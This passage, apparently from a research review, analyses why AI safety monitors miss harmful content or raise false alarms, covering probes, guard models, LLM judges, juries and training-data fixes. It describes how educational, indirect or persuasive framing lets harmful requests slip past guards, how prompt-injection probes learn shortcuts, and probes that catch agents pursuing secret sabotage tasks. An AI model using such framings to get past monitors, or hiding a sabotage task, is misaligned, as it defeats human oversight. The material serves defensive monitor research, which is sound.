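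Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first stages on RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected model answers. In its safety section, apologetic words were strongly correlated with the preferred answer. A judge that simply favoured apologies would therefore score well on many of these items. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any judge does this, and refusing is often the right response to a harmful request.

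### An invented case

The following case is fictional. A monitor checks 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are unsafe and 9,500 are safe. It misses 100 of the unsafe ones and raises 285 false alarms. An analyst who reads the errors notices that many of the misses have an educational framing and that many of the false alarms contain alarming words. The analyst then counts how often each feature appears in the monitor's correct verdicts too:

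| Outputs | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, educational framing | 200 | 80 misses | 40% |
| Unsafe, no such framing | 300 | 20 misses | 6.7% |
| Safe, alarming words | 1,900 | 228 false alarms | 12% |
| Safe, no alarming words | 7,600 | 57 false alarms | 0.75% |

Educational framing appears in 80 of the 100 misses, but this overstates its importance because the monitor would have missed some of those outputs anyway. It missed 6.7% of the unsafe outputs without the framing, and at that rate it would have missed about 13 of the 200 with it. The excess is therefore about 67 misses, with a 95% interval of roughly 52 to 81. The same calculation for alarming words gives an excess of about 214 of the 285 false alarms.

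These figures are associations, and several checks could change what they mean. The cheapest checks come first.

Reviewers start by relabelling all 500 unsafe outputs without seeing the monitor's verdicts or the original labels. If they decide that 67 of the 80 framed misses are harmless, the monitor has missed only 13 of the remaining 133 framed outputs, or 9.8%. That is close to the rate for the other unsafe outputs, so the diagnosis would change to label error. The reviewers should also relabel a sample of the 9,215 safe outputs that the monitor passed. If even 1% of those are unsafe, the monitor has another 92 uncounted misses, which may be very different from the first 100.

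If the labels prove correct, the analyst needs to rerun the monitor on all 500 unsafe outputs to measure replicate noise. Suppose the monitor misses every unsafe output with a probability of 20%, regardless of content. A second run would then miss about 20 of the original 100 misses again, along with about 80 of the 400 outputs that the monitor caught before. Anyone who reran only the original misses wouldn't see the 80 new ones and would think the second run had fixed most of the problem. In the worked case, if nearly all of the 80 framed misses recur over ten runs, replicate noise can't explain them. If many of the verdicts change between runs, the analyst should compare average scores, because framing may have moved the scores close to the threshold.

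Even a stable pattern might be a coincidence, since the analyst chose the features after reading these errors. The analyst next checks whether the features also predict errors in a new batch. If the pattern is real, framing alone should predict misses at an AUROC of about 0.75, and alarming words should predict false alarms at about 0.81. If the new miss rates are close to 20% with and without framing, the original pattern was probably a coincidence. The analyst can also train an auditor on many more features. If its AUROC on the misses reaches 0.90, framing is only part of the explanation.

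The new batch can't show whether framing causes the misses. To test this, editors remove the framing from the 80 missed outputs but leave the dangerous instructions in place, and other people confirm that the results are just as harmful. The editors also make a neutral change of similar size to another copy of each output. Suppose the monitor catches 60 of the 80 outputs without their framing, but only 5 after the neutral change. Framing then accounts for about 55 of the misses, somewhat fewer than the excess suggested. If the monitor catches only 5 in both versions, something else that occurs alongside the framing causes the misses.

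For false alarms, the editors would replace the alarming words in the 228 flagged outputs, for example by changing "kill the process" to "stop the process".

The last check is a learning curve, which requires retraining the monitor. The analyst trains it on increasing amounts of the original kind of data and plots the miss rate separately for outputs with and without the framing. If the miss rate for framed outputs falls steadily towards that of the others, the monitor needed more data. If it stays near 40% while the other rate falls, more of the same data is not reducing the framing's effect.

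### False patterns and missing features

An analyst who tests enough features will find some that appear to predict errors just by chance. In the toxicity data, Ravuru and Srivastava tested 223 rules against each of two labels, for a total of 446 tests. If none of the rules had any real link to a label, about 22 tests would have passed at the usual 5% level. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results, and then required each result to pass again on separate data.

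This problem is worse when there are few misses. If the invented case were a tenth of the size, it would have 50 unsafe outputs and 10 misses, 8 of them among the 20 framed outputs. The miss rates would still be 40% and 6.7%. If framing had no effect, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would happen about 0.6% of the time. That is convincing evidence if the analyst chose the feature in advance. But an analyst who tried 200 unrelated features, each as common as framing, would expect about one of them to show such a split by chance.

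Features that tend to occur together can also produce a false diagnosis. Suppose educational outputs tend to be long and the monitor misses half of all long unsafe outputs but no short ones:

| Unsafe outputs | Long | Short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational framing | 80 of 160 missed | 0 of 40 missed | 80 of 200 missed |
| No such framing | 20 of 40 missed | 0 of 260 missed | 20 of 300 missed |

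The totals are the same as before, including the excess of 67 misses, but framing has no effect once we account for length. Framing would also predict misses in a new batch, as long as educational outputs were still longer. Comparing outputs of similar length would reveal the mistake, and so would removing the framing without shortening the text.

A failure to predict errors is harder to interpret. Suppose a monitor misses an unsafe output exactly when it contains a disclaimer or a numbered list but not both, and each appears independently in half of the unsafe outputs. Neither feature alone predicts misses, so an auditor that only adds up their separate effects would do no better than chance, while one that considered the two together could predict every miss.

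The errors an auditor can find also depend on its input. Kim and colleagues found more errors in a face classifier when their auditor used a separately trained description of the images instead of the classifier's own internal one. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) studies judges that choose the better of two answers. It proves that a judge's scores can look perfectly calibrated to an auditor even when they are biased for a group that the auditor's input does not identify. Naming the group in the input lets the auditor detect and correct that bias.

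In one section of RewardBench2, none of UNMASK's 95 candidate patterns predicted the preferred answer. Ravuru and Srivastava say they cannot tell whether the section has no surface patterns or has some that their rules can't express. An educational tone, for example, could be hard to express as a line of code. If a monitor's errors recur on every run but no auditor can predict them, the errors may come from a feature that nobody has tried, from wrong labels or from chance in the monitor's training. Retraining the monitor with different random starting weights would test the last possibility.

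## Whether more training data removes the errors

When a monitor makes too many errors, developers usually train it on more data. In the two-cue example, more data of the original kind left users with more errors, and the only data that helped was data in which the misleading cue no longer predicted the label. Most studies of real monitors have found similar results, with some exceptions, but few researchers have changed the amount of data without also changing its kind.

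### Larger training sets for activation probes

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar trained monitors on 100, 500 and 2,000 harmful requests, with an equal number of harmless ones. They then tested the monitors on the requests described earlier, whose wording was misleading. The effect of the extra data depended on the monitor's design and on where it read the activations.

More training data hardly improved Latent Guard. When it read the end of the request, its AUROC was 0.63 with 100 examples per class and 0.65 with 2,000. This makes sense because it relies on average activations, which a hundred examples are probably enough to estimate. More data makes the averages more precise, but Latent Guard has no adjustable weights with which to learn that a respectable-sounding reason doesn't make a request harmless. Such persuasive framing still lowered its AUROC by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model.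 The extra data did help with slang, misspellings and similar changes. The drop in AUROC they caused shrank from 0.08 to 0.02.

A linear probe has adjustable weights, and with 2,000 examples per class, persuasive framing no longer lowered the probe's AUROC. The framing still reduced the performance of classifiers that used sentence embeddings of the same examples. A flat learning curve for one monitor therefore doesn't prove that the training data lacks the necessary information.

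More harm labels made the probes worse at the position just before the reply. With 100 examples per class, the linear probe in the median model caught 8.2 percentage points more harmful requests than the model's own refusals did at the same false-alarm rate. Its lead fell to 3.2 points with 500 examples, and with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer than the refusals did. A small neural network probe went from 4.4 points ahead to 8.3 points behind.

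The researchers think that a probe with little training data tracks the model's plan to refuse, which is a fairly good sign of these requests, and that with more harm labels it relies more on a judgment of the request itself. The fall in the disagreement statistic Π from 0.25 to 0.12 fits this explanation. An operator who wants an independent check on the model might not consider the change a loss.

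This experiment changed the kind of training data as well as the amount. The two sources that Latent Guard originally used for harmful requests had only 292 available for training, so the larger sets had to draw on other sources. The added data included less obvious kinds of harm and harmless requests that sound harmful, which may have helped the linear probe more than the larger number of examples did.

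The new examples also seem to have moved some false alarms to a different kind of harmless request. When the researchers set the threshold using only harmless requests with violent or criminal words, the linear probe trained on the larger set beat the model's refusals by 47 percentage points. But at that threshold the probe flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, while the model refused 4%. One flagged request was a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science, placed inside a fictitious system upgrade.

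### Two examples in a judge's instruction

Developers can give an LLM judge new examples without retraining it, by adding them to its instruction. Hu and colleagues did this with two examples at a time, one safe and one unsafe. They tried three pairs taken from requests and three taken from replies. The table gives the average macro F1, which is the F1 score calculated for each of the four severity levels and then averaged:

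| Judge | Text graded | No added examples | Examples from requests | Examples from replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Requests | 0.745 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| GPT-5 | Replies | 0.356 | 0.378 | 0.379 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Requests | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.666 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Replies | 0.363 | 0.377 | 0.389 |

The two examples raised scores on replies by less than 0.03, while the gap between requests and replies was about 0.3 to 0.4. This is weak evidence that more data wouldn't help, because two examples can't convey much of a policy.

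Macro F1 also exaggerates the gap. Only seven of the 5,000 decisions about replies had the highest severity, and without the added examples GPT-5 got all seven wrong. Its F1 for that level was therefore zero, which limited the average across the four levels to at most 0.75.

### A learning curve that keeps rising

The best evidence that more data helps comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). They trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, then used the probes to monitor AI agents with a secret second task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

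The training sets ranged from 3,000 to 152,980 conversations. On 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for this kind of sabotage, AUROC rose with the size of the training set and showed no sign of levelling off. The strongest probe reached 0.987.

However, the researchers had designed the data to make simple shortcuts useless. About three quarters of it consists of conversations in which the assistant first answers truthfully or falsely, and the user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" The label depends on the reply to that question:

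| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Yes" | Honest |
| True | "No" | False |
| False | "Yes" | False |
| False | "No" | Honest |

If the four combinations are equally common, neither the first answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label on its own, so a probe has to relate one to the other. The researchers also used equal numbers of honest and false examples and controlled for conversation length and number of messages. Some examples came from models that wrote their own lies under pressure. The researchers added replies from other sources to the same groups because a probe might otherwise have learned to recognise text that the model had written itself.

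The rising curve therefore shows that more data helps once the researchers have broken the links they know about. It is not evidence that WildGuard would improve with another 150,000 replies in which every refusal is safe. All the training sets covered the same 28 groups of conversations, so the curve can't show how much of the improvement depends on that variety.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many steps of a hidden task. On BashArena, another benchmark of agents with hidden tasks, one of the probes trained on the full dataset had an AUROC of 0.980 on the largest Qwen agent. With false alarms limited to 1%, it missed 27% of the steps the agent took after starting its hidden task.

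### Balancing identity terms

Before language-model guards existed, developers of toxicity classifiers were already adding training data to break links between particular words and the toxic label. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues studied a classifier that gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am gay". The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments in the classifier's training data, but in only 0.5% of comments overall.

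They added harmless Wikipedia passages containing identity terms to the training data until comments with each term were about as likely to be toxic as other comments of similar length. They also trained a control classifier with the same amount of Wikipedia text picked at random. The balanced data made false alarms more even across identity terms without noticeably hurting overall performance. The random text didn't make them more even, so the improvement came from the choice of passages rather than the amount of text.

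The problem persisted in Perspective, which is made by Jigsaw, the Google unit where Dixon and colleagues worked. The 2023 audit described earlier found that Perspective still wrongly flagged comments more often when people disclosed their race or ethnicity. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested several methods for reducing reliance on swear words, identity terms and features of African American English. The methods had limited success, and relabelling the biased data worked better. If annotators have marked harmless comments in a dialect as toxic, adding harmless comments from elsewhere does not correct those labels.

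Counterfactually augmented data takes the idea further by pairing each training example with an edited version that has the opposite label. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked people to make these edits with as few changes as possible. For example, a favourable film review might become unfavourable while the film and its genre stayed the same. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited texts did badly on the other set. Classifiers trained on both sets did well on both and relied less on irrelevant features such as genre.

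*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) showed that a classifier trained on edited examples may learn only the features that editors changed and neglect other valid ones. For example, if most editors reversed a review's sentiment by inserting "not", the classifier might learn little about sarcasm. The edited data can also strengthen misleading links already present.

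### The same number of examples, chosen differently

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, compared chosen and unchosen data for a modern monitor, a linear probe that looks for prompt injections in tool outputs (the emails, files and web pages that an AI agent reads while it works). In the usual training data, the harmful examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the harmless ones are other moments in the same attacked conversations. A probe can therefore learn where in a conversation injections tend to occur. A classifier that used only seven numbers about position and length had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on familiar applications.

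The researchers added several kinds of harmless example to this data. A "clean twin" is the same moment in a run of the same task without an injection. A "look-alike" puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also tested the probes on harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, which no probe had trained on. The table gives median false-alarm rates across six models in familiar applications:

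| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| With the same number of clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Adding clean moments from other positions helped much less than adding the same number of clean twins. Each kind of added example mainly removed the shortcut it was designed to remove, so the training data had to include both twins and look-alikes.

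The twins added fewer than 600 examples to the usual data, which contained at least 17,000 per model. The two-cue example needed many more balanced examples because its misleading cue was the better predictor. An injection is presumably a better sign of an attack than its position is, so a few conflicting examples may be enough to make the probe use the injection.

The improvement only partly carried over to other formats. The final probe, whose training data also included plain-text attacks, flagged 11% of harmless notices in the format it had trained on but 49% in two others. In new applications, training on the chosen data reduced detection of plain-text attacks from 89% to 58% at the default threshold. The probe still ranked ordinary attacks above their clean counterparts about as well as before. Its scores were lower overall in new applications, so a lower threshold might recover some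 of the missed attacks.

### Which style appears under which label

Karne's *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* shows how fine-tuning on chosen data can create a new shortcut. Qwen3Guard missed many harmful requests with indirect wording, so Karne trained it further on 450 of the 647 requests and tested it on the rest. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary requests.

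The table shows the guard's results by training data, averaged over three training runs. "Caught" is the share of 105 held-out indirect requests that the guard flagged. The target model answered all 105. The last two columns give false alarms on harmless requests with indirect wording and on harmless requests with alarming words.

| Unsafe examples | Safe examples | Caught | Indirect, harmless | Alarming words, harmless |
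|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | No further training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Original wordings | Ordinary requests | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Original wordings | Ordinary requests and over-refusal examples | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Three levels of explicitness | Ordinary requests | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Three levels of explicitness | Ordinary requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

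Every trained version except the one with over-refusal examples used 1,350 safe and 1,350 unsafe examples, counting repeats. The differences between those versions therefore come from the kind of data, not the amount.

Only 14 of the 647 original requests were indirect, so training on the original wordings gave the guard almost no examples of indirect harm, and it still missed more than half of the indirect test requests. Rewriting each harmful request at three levels of explicitness corrected this, but indirect wording now appeared mostly under the "unsafe" label. The guard learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm and flagged 16.1% of harmless indirect requests. When Karne rewrote the ordinary requests the same way, indirect wording appeared under both labels, and the false alarm rate fell to 1.1%.

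The over-refusal examples came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. Developers often add such examples, called hard negatives, to reduce false alarms. Many of the OR-Bench requests are indirect and on sensitive subjects, and all were labeled "safe". Hardly any of the unsafe examples were indirect, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety. It caught only 4% of the indirect test requests and none of the harmful requests in a separate test that used persuasion.

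Adding the OR-Bench examples to the version with both sides rewritten cut the guard's detection rate on the separate persuasion test from 36% to 3.5%, though it still caught 91% of the held-out requests. The rewritten requests had helped the guard only with styles similar to their own.

A lower threshold could not have produced the same gains. Even when Karne let the original guard flag 10% of ordinary requests, it caught only 68% of indirect harmful requests. The main pattern also appeared in Llama Guard 3. After training on harmful rewrites alone, it caught 99% of indirect harmful requests, up from 5%, but it also flagged 38% of harmless indirect requests. After training on both harmful and harmless rewrites, it caught 90% and flagged 1.3%.

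The held-out results may overstate how well the method works, because the same language model rewrote the requests for training and testing. On 24 sets of harmful requests from other sources, rewriting both sides raised Qwen3Guard's average detection rate from 44% to 55%, much less than the held-out gain from 24% to 89%.

These experiments used monitors that read requests or tool outputs. For monitors that read replies, the closest evidence is Feng and colleagues' comparison of already trained guards, which can't isolate the effect of the training data. A direct test would be to train the same guard twice, once with harmful replies that begin with a refusal and once without them.

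### The remaining false alarms on alarming words

All the versions in the table flagged more harmless requests with alarming words, such as "how do I kill a Python process", than the untouched guard did. The untouched guard flagged 0.4% of these requests, and the version with both sides rewritten flagged 9.4%. Karne attributes this to the training data, where alarming words appeared in harmful requests but not in the ordinary ones.

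To put those words under both labels, Karne added 450 harmless requests that contained them, each at three levels of explicitness. False alarms fell to 6.8%. Increasing the number of these requests to 1,500 barely helped, lowering the rate to 6.7%. Karne then added a training penalty for moving the scores of harmless examples away from the original guard's scores. This lowered the rate to 4.8%, and the guard still caught 88% of the indirect test requests. On the separate persuasion test, however, this version caught only 23% of harmful requests, compared with 36% before these changes.

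The ordinary requests were also necessary. In one version, all the safe examples contained alarming words. False alarms on such requests fell to 0.3%, but the guard began giving very high scores to many ordinary requests. Keeping false alarms on ordinary requests at 1% required a threshold so high that the guard caught only 40% of the indirect test requests.

A monitor may learn patterns specific to its training dataset even when that dataset has alarming words in both its harmful and harmless examples. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes trained for four models on XSTest, which pairs harmless requests that contain alarming words with harmful ones. The probes' AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on XSTest but between 0.67 and 0.84 on OR-Bench, where the harmless requests were written differently. The probes flagged 29% to 42%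 of OR-Bench's difficult harmless requests.

### How to read a learning curve

A learning curve for a whole test set can hide a rise in errors caused by a misleading feature. Suppose the feature points to the wrong label in 5% of the test items, and more training data raises the error rate on those items from 40% to 60% but lowers it on all other items from 10% to 2%. The overall error rate still falls, from 11.5% to 4.9%.

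Developers should therefore plot errors on the conflicting items separately from errors on the other items, as in the last check of the invented case, and separate misses from false alarms. If errors decrease on both sets of items as training data grows, more data of the same kind will probably help. If errors decrease only on the other items, developers need examples that break the link between the feature and the label.

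If neither curve falls, the cause may be disputed labels, missing information or the monitor's design. For example, Latent Guard's curve was nearly flat, but a linear probe trained on the same examples learned to handle persuasive framing. Training a second type of monitor on the same data is an easy way to check whether the design is the cause.

A falling error curve can be misleading if the mix of examples changes as the dataset grows, as it did for Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar. Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by drawing equally from every group of conversations for each smaller training set.

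Extending a curve beyond the largest training set is also risky, because a curve for conflicting items could fall for a while and then rise again if the monitor switches features. Marty and colleagues' digit networks switched features when they had enough data.

The test set needs enough conflicting items to show a change. With 105 requests, the 95% interval for Karne's detection rate of 89% runs from 83% to 94%, so a test of that size can miss a change of a few points. If the harmless items are all obviously harmless, the curve may show no change. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that harm probes transferred almost perfectly between languages when the harmless requests were easy to recognise. Performance dropped sharply when the harmless requests resembled harmful ones, especially in languages with little training text.

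Developers also need a curve for a dataset from an unrelated source, because it can reveal problems that their own held-out data does not. For example, Karne's own held-out requests did not show the loss of detection on persuasive requests.

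## Whether a different detector removes the errors

An operator who can't get better training data can still change the detector. Lowering the threshold takes minutes, adding a second monitor requires another model call for every item, and replacing or editing a monitor takes longer. Each change can correct some kinds of error but has no effect on others.

### Lowering the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches harmful items that scored just under it, but it can't help much when a misleading feature has pushed a harmful item's score below the scores of most harmless items.

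In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne tried thresholds that flagged between 0.1% and 10% of ordinary requests. The table shows how many of the 344 softened requests described earlier each monitor missed. The target model had refused the blunt versions of these requests but answered the softened ones. The last two columns give the share of refused indirect requests that the monitor caught, divided by the share of answered indirect requests that it caught.

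| Monitor | Missed at 0.1% | Missed at 1% | Missed at 10% | Ratio at 1% | Ratio at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 298 | 177 | 39 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 344 | 245 | 85 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe | 337 | 259 | 93 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Linear probe | 338 | 270 | 107 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Latent Guard | 320 | 261 | 170 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 321 | 272 | 6.4 | 3.1 |

The ratio never fell to 1, so every monitor kept doing better on the requests that the model would have refused anyway. But the ratio is less informative at loose thresholds, because any monitor that flags nearly everything will have a ratio close to 1, so the counts of misses are more useful. Going from 1% to 10% removed 138 of WildGuard's 177 misses but only 49 of Llama Guard 3's 321. WildGuard had apparently given most of the requests it missed fairly high scores, while Llama Guard 3 had ranked most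 of its misses among ordinary requests.

The threshold also depends on which harmless requests the operator uses to set it. Karne reset the thresholds for the same guards with requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chats, and again allowed 1% false alarms. On the same harmful requests, WildGuard's misses rose from 177 to 258 and Qwen3Guard's from 245 to 330.

A badly placed threshold can even create random errors. The scores of gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons before it answers, were bunched so close to 1 that the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate was within a hundred-millionth of 1. Numerical noise then changed some verdicts, and 17% to 25% of requests got a different verdict from one run to the next. Karne took the majority verdict of three runs to reduce this noise.

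### Flagging an item when either monitor does

A second monitor can catch what the first one misses, but it also adds false alarms of its own. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1%, an operator therefore has to raise the threshold at which each monitor flags text.

Karne tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors. With each monitor set to a 1% false-alarm rate, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. However, the pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116 when Karne let it flag that many. When Karne held the pair's combined false-alarm rate at 1%, it missed 163, and no other pair did better. All seven monitors together missed 184.

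Karne's explanation is that the monitors miss the same kinds of request. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed more of the same requests than they would have if their misses were unrelated. But the excess was small. It was largest for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which missed 203 of the same requests, compared with the 180 expected if their misses were unrelated.

Splitting the false-alarm budget seems to matter more. If WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard each flag 0.5% of ordinary requests, they miss 221 and 238 of the 344. With unrelated misses, the number that both miss would be

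344 × (221/344) × (238/344) ≈ 153.

That is exactly what gpt-oss-safeguard misses when it uses the whole 1% false-positive budget alone. Even a completely independent second monitor would not have reduced the misses here, because sharing the budget requires making both monitors much less sensitive.

Combining monitors' scores can work better than combining their verdicts. Karne ranked each monitor's score against its scores for ordinary requests, averaged the two ranks and set one threshold on the average. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard then missed 133 requests, 20 fewer than the best single monitor, and were the only pair to beat it. Every pair that included Llama Guard 3 got worse because averaging in its weak ranking made the other monitor's better ranking less accurate.

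### Juries and average scores

Evaluators often take a majority vote among several LLM judges, sometimes called a jury. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three juries on their pairs of replies. The first contained the larger model from each of five families, and the second contained the smaller ones. For the third, they picked three judges that agreed well with people or resisted misleading additions, including one that favored the reply shown first and one that favored the reply shown second.

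The third jury was the least affected by misleading additions, and all three agreed with human labels about as well as the best single judges. But apologies and the order of the replies still influenced even the best jury. The judges' individual results suggest why:

| Judge in the third jury | Win-rate shift from order | Net preference for apology in ties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | +18 points | +66 |
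| Claude 3 Sonnet | −16 points | +46 |
| Command R Plus | +13 points | −2 |

Llama and Claude have opposite biases about order, which partly cancel. But two of the three judges are biased in the same direction about apologies and can outvote the third. Only one of the 11 judges in the study, Command R, was strongly biased against apologies. A jury can therefore cancel a bias only if someone has already measured it and found judges with the opposite bias. The researchers also chose and scored the third jury using the same tests, so its advantage might be smaller on new data.

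Asking one judge several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on general answer quality rather than safety. Qwen3-1.7B, a small judge, was right on 46.3% of a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. Taking the majority of three votes raised this to 47.5%, and the majority of five raised it to 48.2%. If the judge's errors had been independent across votes, a majority of five would have been right only 43% of the time, because the judge was wrong more often than right and voting would have amplified that.

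The votes barely changed the result because they were nearly copies of each other. Errors had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972 within juries of one Qwen3 model and 0.664 to 0.706 within juries of one MiniMax model. Under the earlier formula for effective votes, five votes count as about 1.04 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95 and about 1.3 at 0.7.

Yang and colleagues also predicted each jury's accuracy from a model in which every item has its own chance q that the judge gets it right. They draw q from a beta distribution with the parameters

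α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1.

Here p is the judge's accuracy on a single vote and ρ is the error correlation. When ρ is 0.95, s is about 0.05, and nearly every q is close to 0 or 1. The judge then gets a given item right almost every time or wrong almost every time, so more votes can't help. On two datasets, this model's predictions were typically off by 0.8 and 0.4 percentage points, while predictions that assumed independent errors were off by 7.8 and 9.3 points. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

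Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts. Debating with the much stronger GLM-5.1 raised the accuracy of decisions involving Qwen3-4B by 24.3 points, to 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 alone was right 90.0% of the time, so an operator could have used it without the debate. Some of the gain may also be an artefact, because the software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't parse a first-round verdict. It kept no log of how often that happened.

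Averaging scores is also a problem when one judge is much more lenient than the others. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade 3,000 chatbot messages about mental health, companionship and coaching. On messages that involved a crisis, such as a user mentioning self-harm, Claude marked 30.8% of the replies as failures and Gemini marked 9.7%. Gemini gave an exemplary score to one reply to a user who had the means of self-harm at hand.

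Suppose two judges each give a dangerous reply 1 out of 5 and a lenient third judge gives it 5. The average is 2.3, so a system that flags scores below 2 would pass the reply. The median is 1, so a system that used the median would flag it, but not if two of the three judges were lenient.

It is less certain that Gemini was the judge that was wrong. The study checked the judges against only one person, a psychologist who works for the researchers' lab and helped design the test. On the 173 messages in that comparison, Gemini scored crisis handling 1.89 points higher than the psychologist did. Keeman and Keeman call their findings directional until more people have rated the messages.

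These results don't contradict Messing's projection that a panel of judges would make a benchmark score more precise, because a precise average can still contain a bias that all the judges share.

### Probes, guards and general models

A different type of monitor may have different weaknesses, since it reads different information or learned from different examples. Fomin compared four monitors on harmful requests and on several kinds of attack. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, and the linear probe read the same model's activations. For each dataset, the probe had trained only on the others. The table gives the share that each monitor caught:

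| Type of prompt | PromptGuard 2 | Llama Guard | LLM judge | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in emails, code or tables | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
| Harmless prompts (false alarms) | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

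Much of this variation probably comes from what developers built each monitor to find. Llama Guard looks for harmful content, and an attempt to extract a password contains none. That explains the miss without a shortcut, and another type of monitor can catch such attempts. Combining monitors that look for different things may therefore be more useful than Karne's pairs, which combined monitors with the same job. Fomin didn't test combinations.

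As the judge, Llama 3.1 8B caught between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions, depending on which of four wordings its own instruction used. The wording that caught 93% told the model to act as a security analyst. It also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts overall and 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

Redesigning the probe mostly improved accuracy on some datasets and reduced it on others. When the probe read the last token before the model's reply instead of the end of the request, its accuracy rose from 43% to 65% on HarmBench but fell from 71% to 29% on a set of malicious emails. Probes that used features from a sparse autoencoder were less accurate on held-out datasets than probes that used raw activations for Llama 3.1 8B (74.5% compared with 81.8%), but more accurate for Gemma-3-27B (76.2% compared with 68.3%). No design was best on every dataset. Kramár and colleagues, whose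 standard probes did badly on long requests, concluded that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work on unfamiliar inputs.

Access to the target model's activations didn't help with Karne's softened requests. At a 1% false-alarm rate, each of the three activation monitors missed more of them than every text guard except Llama Guard 3.

Stronger general models are more promising. In Karne's test, gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 120 billion parameters and reasons about a written policy, had the fewest misses. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar also tried Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. Given a written definition of harm, it detected harmful requests better than the activation monitors and the target model's refusals did. Its developer doesn't disclose its size or training data, so the reason for its advantage is unknown.

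More capable judges also seem to be less sensitive to irrelevant features. In Yang and colleagues' tests of answer quality, swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts but only 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. Across eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and the share of changed verdicts was −0.957. This is an association on one dataset. The newest MiniMax model still changed its verdict on 14.7% of the comparisons and did no better than its predecessors.

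A smaller specialised model can make fewer errors of some kinds and more of others. Keeman and Keeman trained a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on scores they had corrected using the psychologist's ratings. Its chance-corrected agreement with the corrected labels on whether a user was in crisis rose from 0.65 to 0.82, and it caught 92% of crises. It became slightly worse at judging advice and personal boundaries.

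### Switching off part of a guard

Researchers who know which feature misleads a guard can try to remove the guard's response to it. Feng and colleagues tried this for refusal phrases without retraining the guards. They looked for the attention heads (the parts of a language model that carry information between tokens) and neurons that this response depends on, then switched them off.

The method gives every head and neuron a gate m that is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). It runs two partial copies of the guard. One uses the gates as they are, and the other uses 1 − m, so each component works in exactly one copy. Training adjusts only the gates, to minimise

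10 × L(correct) + L(shortcut) + 10 × L(size).

L(correct) is small when the first copy reproduces the guard's usual answers on 150 ordinary replies, half of them refusals. L(shortcut) is small when the second copy reproduces the guard's mistakes on 300 examples in which a refusal phrase had made the guard pass a harmful reply. L(size) is small when the second copy contains few components. For GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, the researchers built the training examples slightly differently. After training, they permanently switch off everything in the second copy, so the repaired guard needs no extra computation to run.

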